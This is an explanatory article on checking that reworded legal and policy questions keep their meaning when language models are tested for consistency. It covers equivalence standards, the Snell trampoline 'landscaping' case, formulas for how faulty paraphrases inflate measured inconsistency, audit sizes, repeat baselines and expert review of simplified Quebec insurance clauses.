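# Checking that reworded legal and policy test questions keep their meaning

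## When two wordings of a legal or policy question are equivalent

A consistency test checks whether an AI system gives the same answer when a researcher rewords a question. The researcher starts with a test item, which is a question together with any statute, contract clause, fact pattern or policy statement it contains. She then writes a rewording, or paraphrase, that should ask the same thing, and puts both versions to the system. The system's measured inconsistency is the share of many such pairs on which its two answers differ. Most researchers run the test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

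The test suits law and policy because it needs no answer key. Nobody can supply one for a point that the courts have yet to decide, and a question such as whether a government should require paid parental leave may have no correct answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked language models about insurance disputes but did not mark them against a single right answer, because they assumed that ordinary readings of a contract vary from person to person. If a model's answer flips when only the phrasing has changed, the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing which answer is right. Consistent answers prove much less, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

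Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when the question does not. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT a question about the word "landscaping" 100 times without changing the wording. They sorted 68 answers as a plain yes, 18 as "could be, but not in the traditional sense" and 14 as "could be, on certain conditions". Two answers drawn at random from such a distribution fall into the same category only about 51% of the time (0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14² ≈ 0.51). A tester therefore needs a repeat baseline, the rate at which a model's answers to identical wording agree, before attributing any disagreement to the rewording.

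A rewording is faulty if it changes the question. A different answer may then be correct, and the tester would count her own mistake as the model's. In law, changing one word can be enough to change the question, so the tester has to decide what "the same question" means.

### Three standards of equivalence

Two wordings have the same everyday meaning if an ordinary reader would take them to say the same thing. They have the same legal meaning if they bind or entitle the same people to the same things, under the same conditions and with the same exceptions, as a reader would understand them in their jurisdiction. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) builds a corpus of simplified French insurance clauses and defines a similar legal standard, under which a text should convey "the legal details and exceptions" and should not misrepresent the law.

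In their example, from Quebec, "automobile" and "vehicle" are close to synonyms in everyday speech but differ in legal usage. An automobile, they write, moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may move by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so changing "automobile" to "vehicle" in a clause about damage makes the clause broader. The Québec Official Publisher's *Automobile Insurance Act* defines an automobile more specifically, as a vehicle that is powered by something other than muscle and is suited to public highways but not rails. On its face, this includes motorcycles, which few people would call automobiles. A sales tax bulletin from Publications du Québec, in effect from September 2002, uses a third term, "road vehicle", which excludes power-assisted bicycles but includes trailers. Each definition applies unless the context indicates otherwise,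 so the same word can cover different machines in two Quebec statutes.

Two wordings can also have the same legal meaning but seem different to an ordinary reader. A drafter who replaces "automobile" with its full statutory definition keeps the legal meaning, but an ordinary reader might think the new sentence covers more than the old one.

A provision's legal force is whether it commands, permits or forbids, and whom and what it covers. Changing "must" to "may" plainly alters that force. "The insurer must defend the insured" imposes a duty, while "the insurer may defend the insured" leaves the insurer free to refuse. Real clauses can carry two kinds of force at once. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024), writing for a US federal appeals court, considered the liability policy of James Snell, an Alabama landscaper whose insurer refused to defend him after a girl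 was hurt on a trampoline he had installed. The policy gave the insurer the "right and duty to defend" him. Rewording that phrase as "must defend" would omit the right, and rewording it as "may defend" would omit the duty.

Logically equivalent wordings can still have different legal meanings. "The policy covers injuries only if they arise from landscaping" and "the policy covers injuries, except those that do not arise from landscaping" cover the same injuries. But under Alabama law, as Branch explained, the insured has to prove that a claim falls within the coverage, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. She read Snell's landscaping clause as a limit on coverage, so he had the burden of proof. Wording the clause as an exception could shift that burden to the insurer, which could change who wins when there is little evidence.

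A consistency test needs wordings that are answer-equivalent, meaning that a competent reader would accept the same answers to both. If A(q) is the set of answers such a reader would accept to wording q, then q and q′ are answer-equivalent when A(q) = A(q′). Answer equivalence depends on the whole question, including its facts. Replacing "vehicle" with "automobile" will usually leave the correct answer unchanged in an item about a pickup truck, but may change it in an item about a bicycle. A change in legal meaning is therefore acceptable if none of the item's facts make the difference matter, though the tester then has to check every item separately. It is safer to preserve the legal meaning of the legal text inside an item, because the answer then stays the same whatever the facts are.

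### What has to stay fixed

The elements a rewording must preserve depend on the kind of text. For each element, the table gives a change that looks small but alters the question.

| Kind of text | Must stay fixed | Original | Faulty rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or contract clause | Duty | The insurer must defend the insured. | The insurer may defend the insured. |
| | Parties | The landlord must give the tenant written notice. | The tenant must receive written notice. |
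| | Conditions | Cover applies only if the injury arises from landscaping. | Cover applies if the injury arises from landscaping. |
| | Exceptions | Dogs may not enter, except guide dogs. | Dogs may not enter. |
| Fact pattern | Every fact that bears on a legal element | The contractor dug a pit, built retaining walls and fitted a trampoline. | The contractor fitted a trampoline. |
| Policy question | Actor | Should the national government require large employers to offer paid parental leave? | Should large employers offer paid parental leave? |
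| | Scope | (same question) | Should the national government require employers to offer paid parental leave? |
| | Strength | (same question) | Should the national government encourage large employers to offer paid parental leave? |
| | Implied alternative | (same question) | Should the national government require large employers to offer paid parental leave, or pay for it from taxes? |

Some of these changes in meaning are easy to miss. "The tenant must receive written notice" no longer identifies who has to give the notice, which may matter to a question about the landlord's liability. Dropping "only" converts a necessary condition into a sufficient one. In the last policy example, the original contrasts a legal requirement with no requirement, while the faulty version contrasts it with public funding. Someone who favours paid leave could answer the two differently without contradicting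 herself.

Fact patterns are harder to reword without changing the question's meaning, because the writer has to know the law to tell which facts matter. Names and street addresses usually don't matter. In Snell's case, the site work clearly could. He excavated a pit, laid a drain, built retaining walls of concrete block and capped them with wood, on a job that also included tree pruning, sod and irrigation. A reader given all these facts has more reason to call the work "landscaping" than one told only that he put in a trampoline.

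A tester can reword the instruction, which tells the model what to decide and how to reply, or the material, which is the statute, clause or story the model has to decide about. Purushothama and colleagues varied the question and left the insurance text and the scenario alone. This keeps the checking manageable, because a reviewer only has to ask whether the new instruction calls for the same decision. If the material changes, someone has to reread it for its legal meaning. But a disputed word often appears in both the contract and the question, and if a tester replaces it in only one, the two no longer match.

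### A worked example: is a trampoline "landscaping"?

Purushothama and colleagues illustrate their method with an item modelled on Snell's case. John, a contractor, is insured against claims arising from his "landscaping" work. The Smith family hires him to install an in-ground trampoline in their backyard. A few years later the Smiths successfully sue him over injuries to their daughter, and he claims on the policy. The question begins "Considering just how 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English" and asks whether John is covered, yes or no. Here are four ways to reword it.

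**"Going only by what ordinary English speakers take 'landscaping' to mean, does the insurance cover John, yes or no?"** This rewording keeps the original question's meaning. It keeps the disputed word, the people whose understanding counts, the restriction to that understanding ("only" replaces "just"), the decision about coverage, and which answer means that John is covered. If a model's answers to the two wordings differ by more than the repeat baseline would predict, the phrasing caused the difference.

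**"Considering just how 'gardening' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English, is John covered, yes or no?"** This rewording is faulty even if the tester also changes "landscaping" to "gardening" in the policy to keep the item consistent. "Gardening" suggests plants, so a reader could reasonably count a trampoline as landscaping but not as gardening. Elsewhere in the item, a near-synonym such as "yard" for "backyard" might do little harm. But even a very close synonym is suspect for the disputed word, because the item tests how that word is understood.

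The wording **"Is John covered by the insurance, yes or no?"** drops the reference to ordinary speakers, so it is naturally read as asking for the legal outcome. Purushothama and colleagues distinguish that outcome from ordinary understanding, which need not match how a judge would resolve the dispute. In Snell's case, the parties argued at length over the meaning of "landscaping", but Branch found no need to settle it. Even if the word was ambiguous and the court construed it in Snell's favour, he lost, because he had ticked "No" when his insurance application asked whether he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. So ordinary speakers can call the work landscaping even though the landscaper is not covered. John's story contains no application form and names no state, so a careful lawyer given the shortened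 question might well answer that it depends.

The question "Considering just how 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English, is John not covered by the insurance, yes or no?" calls for the same decision as asking whether he is covered, but "yes" now means that John has no cover. The two wordings become answer-equivalent only after the tester translates the replies into a common code, as Purushothama and colleagues did when they reported judgements of "covered" and "not covered" in place of yes and no. Without that step, a consistent model will appear to contradict itself every time. The negative wording is still useful because it exposes a model that says "yes" to everything, which would look consistent across the other wordings. But it is less clear, because in English a bare "no" to a negative question can confirm the negative or deny it. The same researchers concede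 that their most convoluted variant, which asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, is complex even for humans.

Adding words to a question can matter as much as replacing them. Waldon and colleagues asked a small open model, Ministral-8B, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and it replied that it could count as a form of landscaping. When they appended "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that such work is not typically landscaping in the traditional sense. A competent reader would accept the same answer to the first question with or without the follow-up, so the reversal is an inconsistency by the standard used here. The follow-up may hint at a "no", as it would in conversation, but it adds no new fact or rule. The result comes from single outputs of one small model, and the researchers offer it as a demonstration of a risk rather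 than an estimate of how common it is.

### When the original is ambiguous

Testers often try to make a rewording clearer than the original, which is a mistake when the original is ambiguous on the point in dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while a vague term such as "tall" has one meaning with no sharp boundary. Many terms are both, and "landscaping" seems to be one.

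Judge Kevin Newsom, who joined Branch's opinion and also wrote his own, consulted dictionaries and was dissatisfied. One definition he found limits landscaping to "altering the plant cover". Another definition, which Snell had taken from Wikipedia, extends it to any activity that changes the visible features of land. Newsom tried to extract a single test and could not. A test that required the improvement to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one that required an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done and thought of as landscaping.

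Either definition can replace "landscaping" in the question. With "altering the plant cover", John's trampoline is almost certainly outside the policy. With "changing the visible features of land", it is almost certainly inside. Both rewordings are clearer than the original and have a respectable source, but each settles a question the original left open. In the notation above, a competent reader would accept either answer to the original, A(q) = {covered, not covered}, but only one answer to the Wikipedia version, A(q′) = {covered}. A model that replies "not covered" to the original and "covered" to the Wikipedia version has given an acceptable answer both times, but the test would count it as inconsistent.

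Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model picks a single meaning for a term that legitimately has several. A tester who clarifies such a term in a paraphrase does the same thing before the model reads the question. The researchers also accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful. Similarly, a clarified question may be a good test item on its own, but it cannot serve as a rewording of the unclear one. To keep the pair equivalent, the tester should leave the disputed word unchanged and reword the rest of the question.

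Even with careful wording, a model might give different answers to an item when both are acceptable, for the same reason that people do. Measured inconsistency then reflects the openness of the question as well as sensitivity to phrasing. The repeat baseline helps separate the two, because a model whose answers vary because the question is open should also vary when the identical wording is repeated. Offering a third option also helps. In the human survey from which Purushothama and colleagues took their materials, respondents could reply "can't decide", but the models had to choose between two answers. Either format can work, but offering the third option in only one of the wordings changes the set of acceptable answers.

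### Changed words and changed law

Lawyers have a particular reason to distrust paraphrase, because courts commonly presume that a difference in statutory wording reflects a difference in meaning. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that when Congress includes certain language in one section of an Act and omits it from another, courts generally presume that it did so on purpose. The Court also presumes that Congress means its amendments to have a real effect (*Stone v. INS*, 1995). A lawyer who sees "automobile" in one section and "vehicle" in the next will therefore look for a difference in meaning before considering that there may be none.

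The presumption that different terms have different meanings concerns how legislatures write, not how testers paraphrase, but it can still affect a test. If a reworded statute uses two terms where the original used one, the text suggests a distinction that nobody intended, so the tester should replace every instance of a term or none. A model that sees both versions in one conversation can draw the same inference. Waldon and colleagues note that, when they wrote, ChatGPT carried history from one chat session to the next by default, so opening a new chat may not be enough to keep the versions separate.

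The presumption that a change of words changes the law yields to context, and it is weak where a legislature reorganises its statutes without meaning to alter them. In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a patent venue provision kept its meaning when revisers replaced "inhabitant" with "resides". Precedent can also fix a meaning that the text alone would not suggest. The Alabama statute behind Snell's defeat refers to any "application which is a part of the policy". Newsom thought that the missing comma before "which" limited the statute to applications that the parties had made part of the policy. The Alabama Supreme Court had read it to cover every application, and the federal judges had to follow that reading. Adding the comma would have changed the law on Newsom's reading but not on the Alabama court's. There is also some doubt about whether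 such presumptions match how people use language. Waldon and colleagues quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark that this "is an empirical question".

In 2007 the US federal courts restyled the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in plainer English, stating that they aimed to change only the style. The drafters had decided to avoid the word "shall", so they replaced it with "should" in Rule 56, which covers when a judge grants judgment without a trial. Comments from practitioners then showed that neither "should" nor "must" fitted the existing case law on how much discretion the judge has. The rule-makers restored "shall" in 2010.

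## How faulty rewordings inflate measured inconsistency

The drafters who restyled Rule 56 learned of their mistake from practitioners. A tester usually has no such readers. Her test may contain thousands of question pairs, and every faulty one she overlooks can raise the model's measured inconsistency.

### The inflation formula

Suppose that a share v of the pairs in a test is faulty and that the rest are sound, meaning that both wordings ask the same question. Let d be the rate at which the model's answers differ on sound pairs, and e the rate at which they differ on faulty pairs. The measured inconsistency, D, is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of pair is:

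D = (1 − v)d + ve

The tester wants to know d, the rate at which the model changes its answer on sound pairs, but she measures D, the rate across all pairs, including faulty ones. If 10% of her pairs are faulty, and the model changes its answer on 5% of the sound pairs and 60% of the faulty ones, then D = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. This is about double the true rate, and the faulty pairs account for 6 of the 10.5 percentage points.

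Subtracting d from both sides gives D − d = v(e − d). The test therefore exaggerates inconsistency whenever the model changes its answer more often on faulty pairs than on sound ones, as a model that responds to the question's meaning should. The exaggeration is proportionally largest for the most consistent models. With the same v and e, a model with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 6.9%, while one with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 24%.

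Faulty pairs can even reverse a ranking, because models differ in e, the rate at which they change their answers on faulty pairs. If 10% of pairs are faulty, a model that reliably detects when "must" has become "may" might change its answer on 90% of faulty pairs and only 2% of sound ones, which gives D = 10.8%. A model that often misses such changes, with rates of 50% and 5%, would score 9.5% and look more consistent, even though it is less consistent on sound pairs.

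A tester who knows v but not e can still put limits on d. Rearranging the formula gives d = (D − ve)/(1 − v), and e must lie between 0 and 1, so

(D − v)/(1 − v) ≤ d ≤ D/(1 − v)

If v is larger than D, the lower limit is zero. In the example, d could be anywhere from 0.6% to 11.7%. The same test result could come from a model that almost never contradicts itself or from one that does so slightly more often than the test measured. To narrow the range, the tester can have someone label a sample of pairs as faulty or sound, then measure e on the faulty ones. If e is between 40% and 80%, d must be between 2.8% and 7.2%.

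Researchers encountered this problem before chatbots, in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that attack language models by swapping words for synonyms. The swaps were supposed to preserve the meaning of the text, but human readers often judged that they had not. When the researchers tightened the programs' limits to better preserve meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the tighter limits also excluded some sound substitutions. Attack programs are especially prone to this error because they search for any substitution that changes the model's answer, and substitutions that change the meaning often do so.

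### Many rewordings of one item

Some testers write many rewordings of each item and call the model inconsistent on that item if any answer changes. Under this rule, faulty rewordings inflate measured inconsistency far more. If each of k rewordings has a probability v of being faulty, independently of the others, the probability that an item has at least one faulty rewording is 1 − (1 − v)^k. The table shows how quickly this probability grows with k when v is 5%. The last column gives the measured inconsistency of a model whose answers never change on sound rewordings but change on 60% of faulty ones.

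| Rewordings per item | Items with at least one faulty rewording | Items on which a perfectly consistent model looks inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% |

Faults are rarely independent in practice. A program that mishandles an exception in a question may drop it from every version it writes, which concentrates the faults in fewer items. At a 5% fault rate, in the extreme case, all the faulty rewordings would belong to 5% of the items. But a tester cannot assume the faults are this concentrated. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings per scenario, so a 5% fault rate would mean an average of 100 faulty versions of each scenario.

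Averaging over pairs limits the damage. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected several paraphrases of each of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. They calculated the probability P that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two versions of a problem. If θ is the share of a problem's versions that the model gets right, and E stands for the average over all problems, then

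P = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

Each problem has two possible answers, and all its versions have the same correct one. A model that gets two versions both right or both wrong has therefore given the same answer twice. If P is the share of pairs where this happens, the measured inconsistency is 1 − P. If a model gives one answer to 19 versions of a problem and the other answer to a faulty twentieth, about 10% of that problem's pairs disagree. A measure that counts any change of answer would mark the whole problem as a failure. The drawback of comparing rewordings with one another is that a fault in either one spoils the pair. When 5% of rewordings are faulty, almost 10% of such pairs contain at least one faulty rewording.

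The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the model's correctness within one problem. Srikanth and colleagues divide its average by the total variance across all versions of all problems, which gives the proportion of the variance that comes from paraphrasing. Consider three models that are each right 80% of the time, so that the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16:

- A model that gets every version of 80% of the problems right, and every version of the others wrong, has P = 100%. Paraphrasing accounts for none of its variance.
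- A model that gets half the problems entirely right, and 60% of the versions right on the other half, has P = 76%. Paraphrasing accounts for 75% of its variance.
- A model that gets four out of five versions of every problem right has P = 68%. Paraphrasing accounts for all of its variance.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these models. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a language model much older and smaller than today's chatbots. On one of their four datasets, it was right about 85% of the time and had a P of about 90%, which corresponds to 38% of its variance.

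The variance measure needs an answer key, which unsettled legal questions lack. It also counts all variation within a problem as an effect of paraphrasing, including variation caused by faulty paraphrases or chance.

### What an audit can establish

To estimate v, the share of faulty pairs, a tester can have a competent reviewer check a random sample of pairs. If the reviewer finds no faults, the full set may still contain some, but the tester can put an upper limit on v. The probability that n randomly chosen pairs are all sound is (1 − v)^n, so the tester can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any v that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − v)^n = 0.05 gives v ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − v) ≈ −v when v is small.

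A clean audit of 30 pairs therefore allows for a fault rate of up to about 10%, which was enough to double the inconsistency in the example above. A clean audit of 100 pairs lowers the limit to 3%, and one of 300 pairs lowers it to 1%. With D = 10.5% and v no higher than 3%, the formula puts d between 7.7% and 10.8%, which is much more useful than the range of 0.6% to 11.7% when v could be as high as 10%. If the reviewer finds faults, the estimate is still rough. Five faults in 100 pairs give an estimated rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

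The 3/n rule holds only if the reviewer catches every fault and the pairs are independent. If she catches only three in four faults, a clean audit of 100 pairs puts the limit at 4% rather than 3%. The pairs are not independent if a tester applies ten reworded instructions to hundreds of items. A reviewer who reads 100 of those pairs will see the same ten rewordings repeatedly, so it is better to read all ten closely.

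Srikanth and colleagues had one member of their team read every paraphrase in the context of its problem and discard the invalid ones. Three other people then labelled a sample of 100 as valid or invalid. Agreement among all four was 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the reviewers applied the same standard, but it does not measure the share of faulty paraphrases that remained.

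Their standard was also looser than a lawyer's would be. They required a paraphrase to fit the situation and keep the correct label the same, but they allowed small additions. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount". That works for a problem about whether a shopper is smiling, but the coupon could decide a dispute over a store's promotional terms.

### The opposite error

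A tester who worries about faulty rewordings may keep only those that barely differ from the original. This lowers v but also changes what d measures. Suppose half of her sound rewordings are near-copies, on which the model changes its answer 2% of the time, and half are substantial rewrites, on which it changes it 8% of the time. The true rate across both groups is 5%, but if she discards the substantial rewrites, she will report 2%. Filters that keep only rewordings with a high similarity score carry this risk.

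Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 paraphrases from people and 7,295 from two paraphrasing programs, one of them based on GPT-3. The people saw the whole problem, while the programs saw only the sentence to reword. RoBERTa was more consistent on the programs' paraphrases in three of the four datasets. Those paraphrases were also closer to the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. One of the researchers had checked both sets for validity, so a difference in the share of faulty paraphrases is unlikely to explain the whole gap in consistency. People seem to have written valid rewordings that the programs did not produce and that were harder for RoBERTa.

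A test can also understate a model's problems when a faulty pair goes unnoticed. If a rewording drops an exception and this changes the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer to both versions is wrong on at least one, but the tester scores it as consistent. In the first example, the model keeps its answer on 40% of the faulty pairs, or 4% of all pairs. Some of those answers may be right, since a change in the question does not always change the answer, but the rest are errors that raise the model's consistency score.

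A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent, whether or not its answers are right. Srikanth and colleagues tested something close to this, a simple word-counting classifier that was perfectly consistent on one dataset but right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

### Separating wording from noise

Even with no faulty pairs, D would include the variation that occurs when the wording stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this variation for hard legal questions. They took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then put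 each question to three models 20 times, word for word, and asked which party should prevail. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

When asked the same questions repeatedly at a temperature of zero, Claude 3.5 named both parties at least once on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers suggest that the cause may be small differences in rounding between servers, or in the order in which processors add up numbers, but they could not establish this because the companies do not publish how their systems run. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. All three models are now old, and the questions had divided judges, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems or easy questions. But they show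 that a repeat baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to zero.

A tester cannot subtract these percentages from D, because each is the share of questions whose 20 answers were not all the same. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and 10% of the pairs disagree if the answers split 19 to 1, while 53% disagree if the answers split evenly. GPT-4o's rate of disagreement per pair over the 500 questions must therefore lie between 4.3% and 22.6%. Even the lower figure is close to the 5% in the first example.

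Each model also needs its own baseline. All three models gave mixed answers on only 24 of the 500 questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme calculate that about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

Let r be the rate at which a model's answers to identical wording disagree, or one minus the repeat baseline. The effect of wording is then d − r. Subtracting r from both sides of the inflation formula gives

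D − r = (1 − v)(d − r) + v(e − r)

so the baseline removes the noise but leaves the faulty pairs in place. If r is 3% in the first example, rewording really costs the model 2 points of consistency. The tester would measure 7.5 points, almost four times as much.

The measured effect of a rewording depends on which wording the researcher repeats as a baseline. Suppose a model answers that John, the trampoline installer, is covered 90% of the time under one wording and 70% of the time under another. An answer to the first wording will match an answer to the second 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Two answers to the first wording will match 82% of the time, and two answers to the second will match 58% of the time. If the researcher repeats only the first wording, the rewording appears to lower agreement by 16 points. If she repeats only the second, the model appears 8 points more consistent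 across wordings than within one. Averaging the two baselines gives 70%, a loss of 4 points.

With the averaged baseline, the loss always equals half the sum of the squared differences between the answer probabilities, here ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, or 4 points. Because the differences are squared, the loss can be small even when rewording changes the probabilities a good deal. A model that always answers "covered" to one wording and "not covered" to the other would lose the full 100 points.

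### A test of 25 judge models

In 2026, researchers applied this subtraction to 25 language models from eight developers. The models acted as judges, rating or comparing texts. The benchmark has 880 items, none of them about law, and each item has two differently worded instructions. The researchers also sent one of the instructions a second time unchanged. Their difference score is the rate of agreement across the two wordings minus the rate of agreement on the repeat, so a negative score means that a model's judgments agreed less often when the instruction was reworded than when it was repeated.

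| Task | Possible answers | Items | Average difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a text is | 1 to 5 | 250 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 250 | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 130 | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 250 | −3.4 points |

The researchers treated a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. They did not count models from the same developer as independent evidence, because such models tend to behave similarly. On that basis, only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded 2 points.

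Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Similarly, a policy question with a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" will tend to produce more inconsistency than a yes-or-no version. However, the yes-or-no version conceals any loss of confidence too small to change the answer.

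The averages leave out models whose answers matched less than 90% of the time when the same wording was repeated, because noise can hide the effect of rewording. The researchers saw this with Claude Haiku 4.5. Through a direct connection, its coherence ratings agreed 99.8% of the time when the wording was repeated and 79.2% across wordings, a loss of 20.6 points. Inside an agent harness (software that manages a model's work on longer tasks), the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The loss was smaller, at 12.4 points, even though the model was less consistent on both measures.

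### The inverted question

The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark. Under most of its instructions for judging truth, "yes" meant that a text was accurate. Under one, the judge had to decide whether the text contained factual errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. The scoring compared only the words "yes" and "no", so it counted a judge as inconsistent for correctly calling the same text accurate under both kinds of instruction. Section 1's question about whether John is "not covered" could cause the same scoring error.

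Under the formula, one such instruction can badly distort a test. If it is one of five, the number per task in the current version, it appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so v = 40%. On those pairs a judge's words differ whenever its verdicts agree, so e = 1 − d. Then D = 0.6d + 0.4(1 − d) = 0.4 + 0.2d. A perfectly consistent judge would have a measured inconsistency of 40%, and one that contradicts itself on a tenth of sound pairs would have 42%.

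Pairs with the inverted instruction produced almost the same rate of disagreement for every judge, and the researchers concluded that a rate that varies so little between models must come from the benchmark. They no longer report the rate because they have withdrawn the data behind it. All twenty current instructions ask for answers in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that this can only make the models look more consistent, since inverted questions are among the hardest. They regard handling inversions as a test of comprehension, which they consider a separate skill.

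The withdrawn version also had a fault that made judges look too consistent. When a judge chose between two texts, the correct one always came first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have scored perfectly. Most judges scored 100%. The current version shows each pair of texts in both orders.

Nobody has independently checked whether the current forty pairs of instructions, ten for each task, are equivalent. The researchers ran an automated audit, which confirmed that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that neither is inverted. They had also asked language models to check the pairs, and the verdict was unanimous. However, they disregard that verdict because they consider the check circular, since it relied on the program that had generated the pairs and on its own equivalence tests.

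Each pair of instructions covers about a tenth of a task's items, so a single bad pair could explain the whole 5.7-point loss on truth if judges changed their answers 57 points more often on that pair than on repeats. A gap that large is unlikely because the instructions are very similar. For example, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". Smaller differences are harder to rule out, such as any between choosing the "better" reply and the "stronger" one.

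Fixing instructions has changed results elsewhere too. In a study of several languages, judge models seemed to react to hedged phrasing when they rated answers one at a time. The effect largely disappeared after the researchers repaired their templates and removed unnatural sentences. However, when the judges compared two equally correct answers, they still strongly preferred the more assertive one.

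### Misread answers

A tester can also create inconsistency when she sorts a model's replies into categories. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to phrasing reported in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve differently worded prompt templates and identified two scoring methods as the main causes. Log-likelihood scoring ranks the possible answers by the probability the model assigns to them, rather than by what it would actually write. Rigid answer matching searches the reply for an expected string, so it marks a correct synonym as wrong. When they had another language model judge whether each reply was correct, scores varied far less between templates and the ranking of the models was stable. Human annotators largely agreed with that judge.

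The conclusion that prompt sensitivity is "largely an artifact" applies to templates placed around benchmark questions, and may not hold when someone rewords a contract clause or a set of facts. The 25 judge models also lost consistency when they only had to reply with one word, letter or number, which leaves little room for a correct synonym. Scoring is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

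A small rate of scoring errors can double the measured inconsistency. Suppose a yes-or-no scorer misreads a share m of replies at random. The probability that it misreads exactly one reply in a pair is s = 2m(1 − m), and if the true inconsistency is D, the measured inconsistency is D + s(1 − 2D). If m is 3% and D is 5%, the tester will measure 10.2%. This increase is about as large as the one caused by the 10% of faulty pairs in the first example.

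The repeat baseline corrects for misreading only if misreading is equally common under both wordings. In the test of judge models, the scorer could not read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies on the relevance task under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. The model also refused about a quarter of the requests in that task, which drew on medical texts. Rewording appeared to cause a loss of 15.8 points, but the researchers declined to interpret the result that way because much of the disagreement came from unreadable replies. They recorded refusals and unreadable replies separately for each wording, which lets a tester catch this problem before blaming the model's judgement.

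## Review by legal experts

Lawyers are the obvious people to judge whether a legal rewording is faulty, but they disagree about this more than a tester might hope. The clearest evidence comes from FrJUDGE, Beauchemin and colleagues' corpus of simplified French insurance clauses. In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) reports knowing of no other collection of texts, in any language, that people have rated for preserved legal meaning.

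### How five law students rated 297 clauses

The researchers took 297 passages of one to five sentences from two Quebec insurance forms, one for homes and one for cars. They chose only passages that a readability formula placed at college level. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo simplified each passage. Five law students at Université Laval, all native French speakers in at least their second year, then compared each simplification with its original. Before they began, they practised on 15 other pairs and received feedback. They had at most five minutes per pair and did not see the rest of the insurance form.

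The students rated how well each simplification preserved legal meaning, which the researchers define as conveying the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. They first sorted the clause into one of 18 types, such as a definition or an exclusion. The type did not affect the score, but choosing it made them consider what such a clause has to contain. They then chose one of three brackets on a scale from 1 to 10.

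| Bracket | Range | Starting score | The simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7 to 10 | 10 | seems to convey the details and exceptions properly |
| Seems imprecise | 2 to 6 | 6 | seems to convey them improperly and slightly misrepresents the law |
| Off-track | 1 | 1 | is obviously wrong |

Finally, they looked for errors and deducted one point for each, though no score could fall below 1. The researchers defined four types of error:

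- A hallucination adds a fact, such as cover for a risk that the original does not mention.
- An omission leaves out an essential fact, such as the maximum amount of cover.
- A consistency error replaces one legal term with different words in different places.
- A confusion contradicts the original, for example on how soon the insured must report a claim.

Under these instructions, the choice of bracket affects the score much more than the errors do. If two students notice the same omission and no other error, but one thinks the text is accurate overall and the other thinks it imprecise, they will score it 9 and 5. On a literal reading, a student who puts a text in the top bracket and then sees that "must" has become "may" should deduct one point and give it 9 out of 10.

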